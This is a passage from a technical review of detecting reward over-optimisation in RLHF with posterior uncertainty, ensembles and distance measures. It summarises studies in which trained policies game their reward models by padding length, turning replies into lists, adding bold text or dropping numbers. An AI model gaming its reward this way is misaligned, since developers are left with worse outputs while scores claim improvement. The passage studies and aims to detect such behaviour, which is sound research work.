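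The threshold is the hardest part of the detector to set. A simple option is to measure the average error standard deviation on fresh responses from the reference policy and raise an alarm when the current policy's average is well above it. In the mixed pool, a batch of 200 unselected candidates has an average error standard deviation of 1.25, with a standard error of 0.05. Three standard errors above that is 1.41. Keeping only candidates with scores above 1 gives an average of 1.46, which would raise the alarm even though stricter selection would still improve quality. This kind of threshold detects that the policy has moved towards responses whose rewards are less certain, which may happen long before any harm.

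Setting a threshold that corresponds to harm requires judgements of quality. One way to get them is to run best-of-n sampling on held-out prompts with increasing n, have people or a gold model judge the winners, and note the average spread at which quality stops improving. The judged responses have to be winners because standard measures of uncertainty are invalid for a candidate chosen for having the highest score, as Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. If 30 options are all truly worth zero, for example, a 95% interval around the highest estimate contains the true value only 47% of the time. A threshold calibrated on unselected responses would have the same error.

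The judgements must also have played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang found that scoring on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in a loop's reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A threshold based on one small set of judgements will be similarly imprecise.

It is also unclear how well a threshold from best-of-n sampling transfers to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation or over-optimisation, and they advise against comparing the two by KL. The relation between proxy and gold reward was more similar across the two methods, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. A spread threshold might transfer better than a KL threshold because spread depends on which responses the policy produces, not on how it came to produce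 them, but this needs testing for each reward model.

Reward, KL divergence and the spread are easier to interpret when plotted together. KL divergence measures all movement, while the spread mainly measures movement in directions that the comparisons did not test, such as the change to lists in the toy embedding. If reward and KL divergence rise while the spread stays flat, the gains may be real, or the reward model may be wrong in a way that its posterior doesn't reflect.

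The detector's output should not be part of the policy's reward if it is to serve as an independent check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that metrics used for early stopping or as penalties come under optimisation pressure and become less reliable as a result.

### Judging the alarms

Testing a detector requires gold or human scores that the detector doesn't use. The onset of over-optimisation is the step at which a run's smoothed gold reward peaks before a lasting fall. A true alarm goes off at or before the onset, and a false alarm goes off in a run with no onset. The detector misses an onset if the alarm comes later or not at all. Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the onset, or the corresponding change in KL divergence.

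Some of the test runs have to be healthy, since otherwise a detector that flagged every run would score perfectly. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated training runs, 60% of which over-optimised. Stopping every run at the halfway point caught all of the bad runs but also stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping a run after its score on a separate quality test fell twice in a row caught 99% of the bad runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. The simulated curves had a clear peak, so real runs would probably be harder to classify. The two-fall rule also has to wait for quality to fall, so it gives no lead time, which is the one thing that posterior spread might add.

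The share of alarms that are true depends on how common over-optimisation is. If a detector catches 90% of bad runs and sounds a false alarm in 5% of healthy ones, 96% of its alarms are true when 60% of runs are bad, but only 49% are true when 5% of runs are bad. More frequent checks also raise the chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold three standard errors above normal has about a 0.13% chance of a false alarm at each check, or about 13% over 100 independent checks. Requiring two consecutive alarms reduces this chance but gives somewhat later warning.

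A short lead time may mean nothing, because the onset of reward hacking is itself uncertain. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a language model judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, to see when the policy began to exploit it. They located the onset with 12 different pairs of thresholds. The estimates ranged from step 91 to 95 in one run and from 301 to 443 in another, so a lead time of 50 steps would be convincing only in the first run. Because the onset also varies between runs with identical settings, *SimHack* (2026) predicts a distribution of onset times instead of a single step, and a lead time from one run is weak evidence.

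A longer lead time can be worse, because stopping early gives up real improvement. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with distance measured by the square root of the KL divergence, stopping 80% of the way to the peak gives 96% of the maximum gain in gold reward, stopping halfway gives 75%, and stopping a fifth of the way gives 36%. Results should include the gold reward at the alarm as well as the lead time.

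Finally, the posterior helps detection only if an alarm based on its spread beats simpler alarms. Spread, reward and KL divergence all tend to rise during training, so a spread alarm could look successful just by tracking how long training has run. A fair test compares it with an alarm based on KL divergence or reward alone, set to the same false alarm rate.

### Flagging a response and flagging a run

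The same spread can flag individual responses, such as which of n candidates to reject, but this use depends more on the accuracy of each estimate. In best-of-n experiments on school mathematics problems, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that accuracy when selecting by reward alone peaked at 79.3% but was only 71.5% with 512 candidates. They lowered the scores of unusual responses, which they identified by how badly a small network predicted the reward model's internal features. They standardised both the reward and this prediction error using a separate set of responses. It makes sense to standardise posterior spread too, because its raw size varies between reward models.

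A flagged response has an unreliable score but isn't necessarily bad. In the mixed pool, a noisy candidate with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.89. It has an 81% chance of being better than the average candidate, but only a 0.4% chance of matching the expected quality of a precise candidate with the same score. Rejecting it makes sense if a precise candidate with a score of 2 is available, because that candidate's expected quality is 1.6. If the alternative is a random draw from the pool, the flagged response is the better choice.

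Flagging a run relies on small changes that many responses share. Wang and colleagues observe that a single response may read well, and that the trick becomes visible only when early and late training are compared. Two monitors that examined the policy's outputs step by step missed three of their six runs. A language model agent that could compare different stages of the training log found all six, placing the onsets a total of 11 steps outside the reference intervals. Because the agent had the complete log, including what happened after the onset, this result shows that comparison over time helps, but not whether it can give advance warning. Tracking the batch average of the spread allows the same kind of comparison during training, and the average can cross its threshold even when no single response has a spread high enough to reject.

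## Which reward errors the posterior registers and which it misses

The posterior is wide where the comparisons do not determine the reward, but reward errors can have other causes. Annotators may prefer something the developer does not want, or the reward model's features may fail to separate good responses from bad ones. In either case, the posterior can be narrow around the wrong reward, and a policy can exploit the error without increasing the posterior uncertainty.

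### One response, three kinds of error

Take a linear reward with two features, quality and a formatting cue such as bold text:

r = w(quality) × quality + w(cue) × cue

The developer wants a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on the cue, and both weights have standard normal priors. A policy produces a response with 4 units of cue and the same quality as the reference response, so its intended reward relative to the reference is 0. The reward model could overrate this response for any of three reasons.

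The cue may be correlated with quality in the training data. If careful writers also format their answers well, every training pair might differ by one unit in both features. The comparisons then determine the sum of the two weights, which is estimated at 1, but not their difference, which keeps its prior variance of 2. Each weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The response gets an estimated reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 × 0.71 = 2.83, so a detector would flag it. The detector would also flag a response with 4 units of quality and no cue, which has the same estimate and standard deviation.

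Annotators may instead favour the cue. Suppose they choose as if its weight were 0.5, so they pick the answer with an extra unit of formatting 62% of the time when two answers are equally good. As they compare more such pairs, the estimate of the weight becomes more precise. The estimated reward again approaches 2, but its spread now approaches 0.

Finally, the embedding may contain the cue but not quality. If the training pairs differ in both features, the model attributes the preferences entirely to the cue. The cue's weight approaches 1 and the estimated reward approaches 4. Two responses that differ only in quality have the same embedding, so the estimated difference in their rewards and its standard deviation are both exactly 0.

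The table gives the estimated reward of the response, followed by its posterior spread.

| Source of error | 100 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled cue | 1.95, 2.86 | 2.00, 2.83 |
| Favoured cue | 1.92, 0.81 | 2.00, 0.08 |
| Missing feature | 3.81, 0.87 | 4.00, 0.09 |

More comparisons of the same kind do not reduce the error in any row. With 10,000 comparisons, the error is 0.7 posterior standard deviations for the entangled cue, 24 for the favoured cue and 44 for the missing feature.

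### Narrowing around the wrong answer

Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a posterior becomes normal as the number of observations n grows, given suitable conditions, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves a version for concave log-likelihoods and log-concave priors, which covers a linear Bradley-Terry reward with normal priors. The theorem requires the expected log-likelihood to curve downwards in every direction at its peak. Entangled data violate this condition because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior stays wide in that direction. The favoured-cue data satisfy the condition, and 100 times as many comparisons make the posterior ten times narrower.

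The posterior can settle on parameters other than the ones the developer wants. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that when a model cannot reproduce the process behind the data, the posterior concentrates near the best-fitting parameters, those that minimise the KL divergence from that process, even though they are wrong.

Whether this describes the favoured cue depends on what the reward is meant to represent. The linear reward is a correct model of the annotators, and the posterior recovers their true weights. But it is misspecified as a model of intended quality, because it assumes that labels depend only on quality and random noise. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, notes that the best-fitting parameter can differ from the parameter of interest. Here the best-fitting value is 0.5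 and the value of interest is 0, a difference that cannot be detected from the labels.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that human annotators and GPT-4 both tend to choose responses with bold text and lists, with GPT-4 showing the stronger preference. They collected 200 responses with each kind of formatting, removed only the formatting, and had several models compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time, and one open Bradley-Terry reward model chose it 95.5%.

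Very little data can produce this bias. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs without bold text, it chose the bold version 57.5% of the time. After they added pairs that favoured bold text (0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs), the figure rose to 88%. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on data with 0.7% bold-favouring pairs and 1.4% list-favouring pairs chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. In the linear example, 500 pairs that all favour the cue would give it a weight of about 4.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a few hundred consistent labels can make the posterior both wrong and narrow.

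What counts as intended quality is the developer's decision, not a fact about the data, so a reward for bold text is not necessarily an error if people like bold text. But Zhang, Xiong and colleagues point out that even a genuine taste for formatting causes trouble in training, because a policy can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content. People who like a little bold text may also dislike a page full of it, and a linear reward cannot represent that.

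### Preferences that no single score fits

Human preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, perhaps because each response is strongest on a different criterion. No set of scores can represent this cycle. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. After 100 comparisons of each pair, the posterior standard deviation of the difference between any two scores is 0.16, although a 70% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.85.

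Checking the predicted 50% against the observed 70% would reveal the cycle, although the spread does not. This check needs several comparisons among the same responses, but each response in HH-RLHF appears in only one. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use no scores and directly optimise the probability that the policy's responses beat another policy's. These methods can accommodate cycles, but any uncertainty measure would then have to apply to preference probabilities instead of rewards.

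Disagreement among annotators causes a different failure. If half of them give the formatting cue a weight of 3 and the rest ignore it, they prefer a response with one extra unit of the cue 73% of the time on average, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a weight of about 0.98. For 4 extra units, the model predicts a preference of 98%, but the true figure is 75% because half of the annotators are still indifferent. The model therefore overestimates the preference at the large differences that optimisation produces, even though it fits the small differences in its training data.

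Differences between annotators can also make the posterior too narrow. The posterior variance is approximately D⁻¹, where D is the curvature of the log-likelihood. But the estimate varies across datasets with variance D⁻¹VD⁻¹, where V is the variance of the log-likelihood's gradient. Bochkina calls this the sandwich covariance. The two variances agree when the model is correct, because D then equals V.

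For example, suppose 50 annotators each label 20 pairs that differ by one unit of cue, and each annotator is equally likely to have a weight of 2 or −2. The best single weight for the population is 0. A posterior that treats the 1,000 labels as independent has a standard deviation of 0.06, but the estimate's standard deviation across panels of 50 is 0.22. Its 95% interval would contain the population's best weight only about 43% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that under misspecification the coverage of such intervals can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

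Models with separate parameters for each annotator would restore much of the missing uncertainty. Liu and colleagues review several such models. Some estimate how reliably each annotator follows the shared reward, and others fit a separate reward for each annotator. The developer would still have to decide whose preferences the policy should serve.

### What frozen features hide

When the network's features are treated as fixed, a weakly encoded feature does almost as much damage as the absent one in the missing-feature row. Suppose the embedding contains quality at a tenth of its strength and the cue at full strength, and the training data don't separate the two. Attributing the reward entirely to quality would then require a weight of 10, which is extremely improbable under the standard normal prior. With plentiful data, the response with 4 units of cue gets an estimated reward of 3.96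 with a spread of only 0.40, compared with 2.00 and 2.83 from the same data when the embedding contained both features at full strength.

An ensemble of heads on one frozen network has the same weakness. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads, with 20,480 parameters in total, on a shared Gemma 2B model. If the shared model gives two responses the same final embedding, each head must give both responses the same score. LoRA adapters let the features change. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of LoRA models resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. But every adapter starts from the same pretrained network, so a feature that the network barely encodes may stay weak in all of them.

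### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue that uncertainty calculated from the preference data alone leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained representation. To find out how much this matters, they pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

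Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, used human preference pairs. The third was to summarise news articles without contradicting them, and its reward models learned from labels showing whether one text follows from another.

On held-out data resembling the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 points). Their rewards diverged once one of them selected the responses. The table shows the average reward of the best of n Reddit summaries, as scored by the 3-billion-parameter model that chose them and by the others.

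| n | Model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the reward model that chose the summaries scored them 0.53 points higher than models with different pretraining did, but only 0.25 points higher than models with the same pretraining did. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would miss about half of this gap. During reinforcement learning, the reward models also agreed less over time about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak or their pretraining differed.

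This pattern fits the entangled cue, where many reward functions explain the training comparisons equally well and optimisation moves the policy to responses on which they disagree. The pattern is the study's strongest evidence that the spread across reward models can signal over-optimisation.

Ensembles of five reward models also gave better policies than single models. When five models with different pretraining selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, a larger T5 model scored that summary above an ordinary one 90.0% of the time. The rate was 87.3% when the five shared their pretraining and 85.3% with a single model. Averaging the five models' scores did about as well as subtracting the standard deviation from the average.

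The gap was wider in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. On the assistant task, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 and scored the resulting policies with the larger T5 model. The score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the average of five that shared their pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the average of five that did not. The T5 evaluator may have shared some of the reward models' errors, because it was trained on the same preference data. Over-optimisation appeared greater when the judge was PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data.

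### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that even the most diverse ensembles failed to stop, and found five:

- About half of the assistant's replies became lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers.

These exploits probably have different causes. Only about 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, whether preferred or rejected. The data therefore gave little direct support to lists, and a good posterior should have been uncertain about their value. The ensemble members agreed anyway, perhaps because similar networks encode list formatting strongly and extrapolate in the same way. Length is closer to the favoured cue, since annotators did prefer slightly longer summaries, though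 not nearly as long as the policy's. In the news task, the labels covered only factual consistency. A short summary without numbers is less likely to contradict its source, so the reward models' scores fit the labels but were a poor measure of a summary's usefulness.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the agreement by noting that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. They expect the same problem in other methods that ignore distance from the data, such as Monte Carlo dropout. Measuring distance would help with summaries twice as long as normal, but less with lists, because a single list is not unusual in data where 8% of replies are lists. If a policy starts writing lists half the time, only a measure computed over the whole batch would show the change.

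Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limit of ensembles mathematically. They split each member's error into a part c that all members share and an independent part u of its own. For J members,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average variance between members = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Suppose Var(c) is 1, Var(u) is 0.25 and J is 5. The error in the average score then has a standard deviation of 1.02, but the variance between members is only 0.20, which would put that standard deviation at 0.45. Adding members reduces only Var(u)/J, which already contributes just 0.05 to the error variance.

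No calculation on the members' scores can recover the shared part of their error, c. If a response's true quality were one point higher and every member's error one point lower, the scores would be the same. Measuring c therefore requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or an automatic check of the answer.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models can bring the proxy closer to the gold reward, and calculates the rate. This depends on the models' errors cancelling, and in practice many do not. In a test by Afrin and Shihab on models from three families, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another learned judge. That judge's own noise looks like an error shared by all four, so the true number of independent judges may be higher.

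### More diverse pretraining

The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest building ensembles from models with different pretraining. This helps with the entangled cue, because such models are more likely to divide the credit between the features differently. It can also help with the missing feature if at least one member encodes it, because that member will disagree with the rest. It doesn't help with the favoured cue, because every member learns the same bias from the same labels.

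Even models from different developers can share exploitable errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards averaged over its own judgement and those of a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral model. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the average reward kept rising.

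### Richer priors

A prior under which formatting matters little can correct the entangled-cue error. If the cue's weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the response with 4 units of cue gets an estimated reward of 0.04 and a spread of 0.40. The same prior only delays the favoured-cue error, where the estimate is about 0.4 after 100 comparisons but back up to 1.9 after 10,000. It cannot help with a missing feature, because there is no weight to put the prior on.

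This approach requires knowing in advance which features are cues. The sparse prior of Duan and colleagues avoids this by favouring explanations with few active factors. In a test on pairs whose worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. However, sparsity alone cannot determine which of two perfectly entangled features to drop. If exactly one matters and each is equally likely to be the one, the reward of the example response is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2. This uncertainty is still a useful warning, but a variational approximation that settles on one explanation would lose it.

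A prior that excludes the true weight can produce a narrow posterior around the wrong value. Suppose annotators dislike the cue, with a weight of −0.5, but the prior allows only non-negative weights. The posterior then settles at the edge of the allowed range, a kind of misspecification that Brunel also covers. After 1,000 comparisons, an exponential prior would give a weight close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.008, while a normal prior would give roughly the right weight with a standard deviation of 0.065. A network like the one Duan and colleagues trained might avoid this by learning a factor that is active when the cue is absent.

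A distance-based kernel would give high posterior uncertainty to a response with 4 units of a cue if no training pair went beyond 1 unit, even if annotators favour the cue within that range. The kernel cannot distinguish between responses that have the same embedding.

### Targeted comparisons

The most direct way to correct for the entangled cue is to collect new comparisons, and the posterior can help choose them. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select pairs for annotation when their reward difference has the highest posterior variance. In the entangled data, pairs that differ only in the cue have a high variance for their size. If annotators were indifferent between the two responses in such pairs, a hundred of these comparisons would cut the estimated reward of the example response from 2 to 0.15 and its spread from 2.83 to 0.77.

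The benefit depends on the quality of the spread. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected the ensemble members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model.

More labels from the same annotators only make the posterior more confident about the favoured cue. Correcting the error requires different labels, for instance from asking annotators a different question. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found weaker formatting biases in UltraFeedback, a dataset whose GPT-4 labels came from separate ratings of qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. One reward model that scores several such qualities chose responses with lists 50.5% of the time, which is essentially no preference, but chose those with bold text 98% of the time. Comparisons between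 equally good responses with different formatting would also help if annotators were told to ignore formatting.

Choosing pairs by posterior variance cannot reveal the missing feature. When two responses have the same embedding, the variance of their reward difference is zero, so the method would never select them. Randomly chosen pairs could reveal the problem, because annotators would consistently prefer one response where the model predicts 50%. To correct the scores, the developer would also need to retrain the features or replace the underlying model.

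## Tests of the signal

Worked examples can show when posterior spread ought to reveal over-optimisation, but not how often it does with real reward models. Researchers have checked uncertainty estimates on fixed sets of preference pairs and recorded uncertainty while a policy exploits its reward model. In the second kind of test, uncertainty rises as the proxy and gold rewards diverge. That is encouraging, but many other quantities rise over the same steps, and no published test appears to show that posterior spread gives a better warning than the step number or the KL divergence.

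### Fixed preference pairs

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison and covers four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen network, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout on a model trained with DPO, and a Bayesian linear head with a Laplace approximation. The starting models were general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models (Qwen3 models further trained on preferences) with up to 8 billion. The paper trains each method on three datasets in turn, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 preference pairs, and tests it on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

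*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals around the two rewards do not overlap. A good method makes many confident correct predictions and few confident wrong ones. With a for the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, C for the share that are confident and correct, and W for the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

score = C / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − W / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

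The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The size of the starting model, and whether it had already been trained on preferences, affected scores more than the choice of method did. Larger models scored better, but the gains shrank with size, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident. The evidence on size is mixed, though, because the small models were also slightly overconfident on the few pairs where their predictions were far from 50%.

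This score also rewards plain accuracy. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly and reports no uncertainty, so that every prediction counts as confident, would score 0.62. Suppose a second model ranks 80% correctly, and its intervals overlap for three-quarters of its errors but only a quarter of its correct predictions. Its uncertainty estimates are useful, but it would score only 0.58. The Skywork models were more accurate than the general ones, so their higher scores are only partly evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

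The predictions appear well calibrated. The average difference between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies was typically below 0.10. The amount by which observed frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds was typically below 0.04, and below 0.01 for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models that the paper examines in detail, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

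The second figure penalises only bounds that are too narrow. A method that gave every pair bounds of 0% and 100% would have an error of zero but would be uninformative. The width of the bounds is also a tuning choice. *RewardUQ* extends them two standard deviations either side of the reward for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head. A normal posterior has 38% of its probability within half a standard deviation of its mean, so these results do not show that the Bayesian head's raw spread is the right size.

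*RewardUQ* deliberately trained no policy, to assess the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. The test responses were not optimised against these reward models, so good calibration on them is weak evidence of good calibration on the responses a policy produces when optimised for high scores.

Earlier evidence from fixed data was less favourable. Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that a reward model ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Some weakness is unavoidable, because the ensemble's spread predicts the typical size of an error and any single error may happen to be small. In the mixed pool of precise and noisy candidates from the section on selection, the true error standard deviation correlates at only 0.56 with the absolute error. A perfect posterior would do no better, so a ceiling of this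 kind is a better benchmark for a measured correlation than 1.

### Uncertainty while a policy trains

The most direct test dates from 2024. Zhang, Ton and colleagues wanted to know whether their embedding-based width, which measures how unfamiliar a response is, would rise as a policy over-optimised. They ran the experiment on two tasks, dialogue with an assistant and summaries of Reddit posts, in the following steps:

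1. Train a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters on human preferences.
2. Relabel half of the preference data by sampling each label from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, then mislabel 30% of the pairs at random.
3. Train a 7-billion-parameter proxy on those labels. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 69% for dialogue and 76% for summaries.
4. Train a 7-billion-parameter policy against the proxy with PPO for 1,500 steps, with no KL penalty, to provoke severe over-optimisation.
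5. Save the policy's responses every 10 steps, and compute their proxy reward, gold reward and uncertainty.

On both tasks the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward eventually fell, and the width generally rose as the gap between them grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, about the same total size as the single proxy, did worse. On the summaries its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models this small learned the preferences poorly.

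In an appendix to the same paper, Zhang and colleagues test a Gaussian process on the proxy's last-layer embeddings, a method that comes closer to a Bayesian posterior. On dialogue, its uncertainty behaved much like the width. On summaries, it rose markedly between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. Zhang and colleagues consider this a flaw and prefer their width, which did not rise in that period.

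The early rise was a false reading if the signal is meant to measure the current gap. If it is meant to warn of a later fall in gold reward, it should rise before the peak, though stopping the run at that point might have given up real improvement. We cannot tell from one run which description is right, because a signal that rises early in every run would look the same.

The Gaussian process is also not a posterior over Bradley-Terry rewards. It treats the reward model's own scores for 2,000 training responses as its observations, and its variance is

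k(e, e) − k(e, E)(K + s²I)⁻¹k(E, e)

where e is the embedding of the new response, E the embeddings of the training responses, k the kernel, K the matrix of kernel values among the training responses, and s² the noise variance. No label appears in this formula, nor does any record of which responses annotators compared. Once someone has fixed the kernel and the noise, the variance depends only on where the new response lies relative to the old ones. Like the width, it therefore measures unfamiliarity, and a posterior built from feature differences could behave differently.

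The gap between proxy and gold reward is an awkward target because it depends on the scales of the two models. If the gold model scores one response a point above another, it prefers the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers this to 59%, and a proxy that fitted the noisy labels perfectly would score the two responses only 0.37 points apart. Training that raised true quality would then change the gap even if the proxy ranked every pair correctly. The peak in gold reward avoids this problem because rescaling either model doesn't change when the peak occurs.

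### What time alone could produce

Posterior spread and the gap between proxy and gold reward both tend to rise during training. Any two quantities that rise over 1,500 steps will be correlated across those steps, whether or not one carries information about the other.

A small model shows how strong the effect can be. Let time t run evenly from 0 to 1, and let

gap = t + noise

uncertainty = t + separate noise

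where each noise term has a standard deviation of 0.1. Apart from time, the two have nothing in common. Their correlation across the run is nevertheless 0.89. The step number does even better, with a correlation of 0.94 with the gap, and it needs no reward model at all. Once the step number is known, the uncertainty adds nothing.

Zhang and colleagues' plots of uncertainty against the gap can't rule out this explanation. The small ensemble failed on summaries, which shows that an uncertainty measure need not rise with training. The width therefore passed a test it could have failed, but a simple count of training steps would also have passed.

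The relevant sample size for judging an alarm is the number of runs, because each run has at most one onset of over-optimisation. Each run gave about 150 measurements, but neighbouring ones come from nearly the same policy, so logging more often would not enlarge the sample.

### Comparing responses from the same step

A researcher could remove the effect of training time by comparing responses from the policy at a single step. They would draw several responses to each prompt and check whether those with the largest posterior spread also have the largest errors relative to the others. The average result over prompts and steps would show whether the spread distinguishes bad scores from good ones or only tracks how long training has lasted.

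It also matters to test the signal among responses to the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2026 study by Landesberg in which a language model judge chose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores agreed much better with the labels across the whole dataset than among responses to the same prompt, because differences between prompts dominated the overall correlation. Similarly, a posterior spread that is larger for difficult prompts could look informative across a dataset without helping to decide which response to a given prompt to distrust.

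Afrin and Shihab's experiment includes a small test of this kind. Five judges scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer to 12 problems, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the judges gave 13. At least one candidate was correct for about 44 of the problems, so both rules failed on most of the problems where a correct answer was available. The difference of one problem is well within chance, since the 95% interval for the penalty's effect runs from 1.7 percentage points worse to 4.2 points better. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems it was given, which made it hard for any rule to show an advantage, so the test is weak evidence against disagreement as a signal and provides none for it.

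The nearest positive result comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained a reward model to pass each response through a compressed internal representation, which keeps what helps to predict preferences and discards the rest. For the representation x of a new response they then calculated

distance = √((x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m))

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the representations of responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if ordinary responses rarely vary in that direction. GPT-4 separately labelled which of the trained policy's responses showed common signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution.

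The hacked responses lay much further from the original ones than the normal responses did. Since both groups came from the same trained policy, the length of training cannot explain the difference. Miao and colleagues found this pattern with four language models, each tested on 15 datasets. To assess a whole run, they measured the share of responses at distances that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses should reach. They proposed using this share to decide when to stop training early.

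This makes it more plausible that a reward model's internal features can reveal exploitation, but the result may not carry over to posterior spread, for two reasons. First, although the distance formula has the same form as the variance from a linear head, S describes how ordinary responses vary, while the posterior covariance depends on what annotators compared. Second, and more seriously, Miao and colleagues saw the pattern only in their compressed representation, not in standard reward models, so hacked responses may not stand out in the features used by a posterior over the last layer of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The GPT-4 labels also cover only recognised kinds of hacking, so the result does not show how the distance responds to a new kind.

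### KL divergence and healthy runs

KL divergence is the obvious alternative to posterior spread, because developers already compute it and it needs no extra model. Zhang and colleagues plotted their proxy and gold rewards against KL divergence as well as training steps, so their runs contained the data needed to compare the two signals. The comparison would test whether, among policies at the same KL divergence, those with greater uncertainty have lost more gold reward. If they have not, the uncertainty is just another measure of distance from the reference policy, and one that takes more computation.

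The test would also need healthy runs. Zhang and colleagues trained policies that kept a high gold reward, and the uncertainty stayed stable in those runs. But the training objective discouraged uncertain rewards, which partly explains the stability. A proper control would be a run whose gold reward keeps improving even though nothing in its objective limits the uncertainty. A better reward model, a narrower task or less training might produce such a run.

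Such tests may be missing because enough runs would take too much computing time. At the usual 95% confidence level, an alarm that caught two bad runs out of two could still have a true detection rate as low as 22%, and showing that false alarms occur in fewer than 5% of healthy runs would take 59 healthy runs with no false alarms. Each PPO run in Zhang and colleagues' experiment took about two days on a machine with eight graphics processors, so 59 runs would take that machine nearly four months. Smaller models would make the test feasible, though its results might not hold for large ones.

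In *EvalStop*'s simulated bad runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through. The two-fall rule of Zhang, Sun and colleagues uses a downstream evaluation score, such as a benchmark result, and 98% of its stops were correct. A rule that stopped a run when the training loss levelled off stopped only 38% of the bad runs and also stopped 25% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both.

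These figures depend on how precisely the evaluation measures quality. The table shows results for the two-fall rule at three levels of random noise in the score. In a bad run, quality drops by a total of 0.10 to 0.30.

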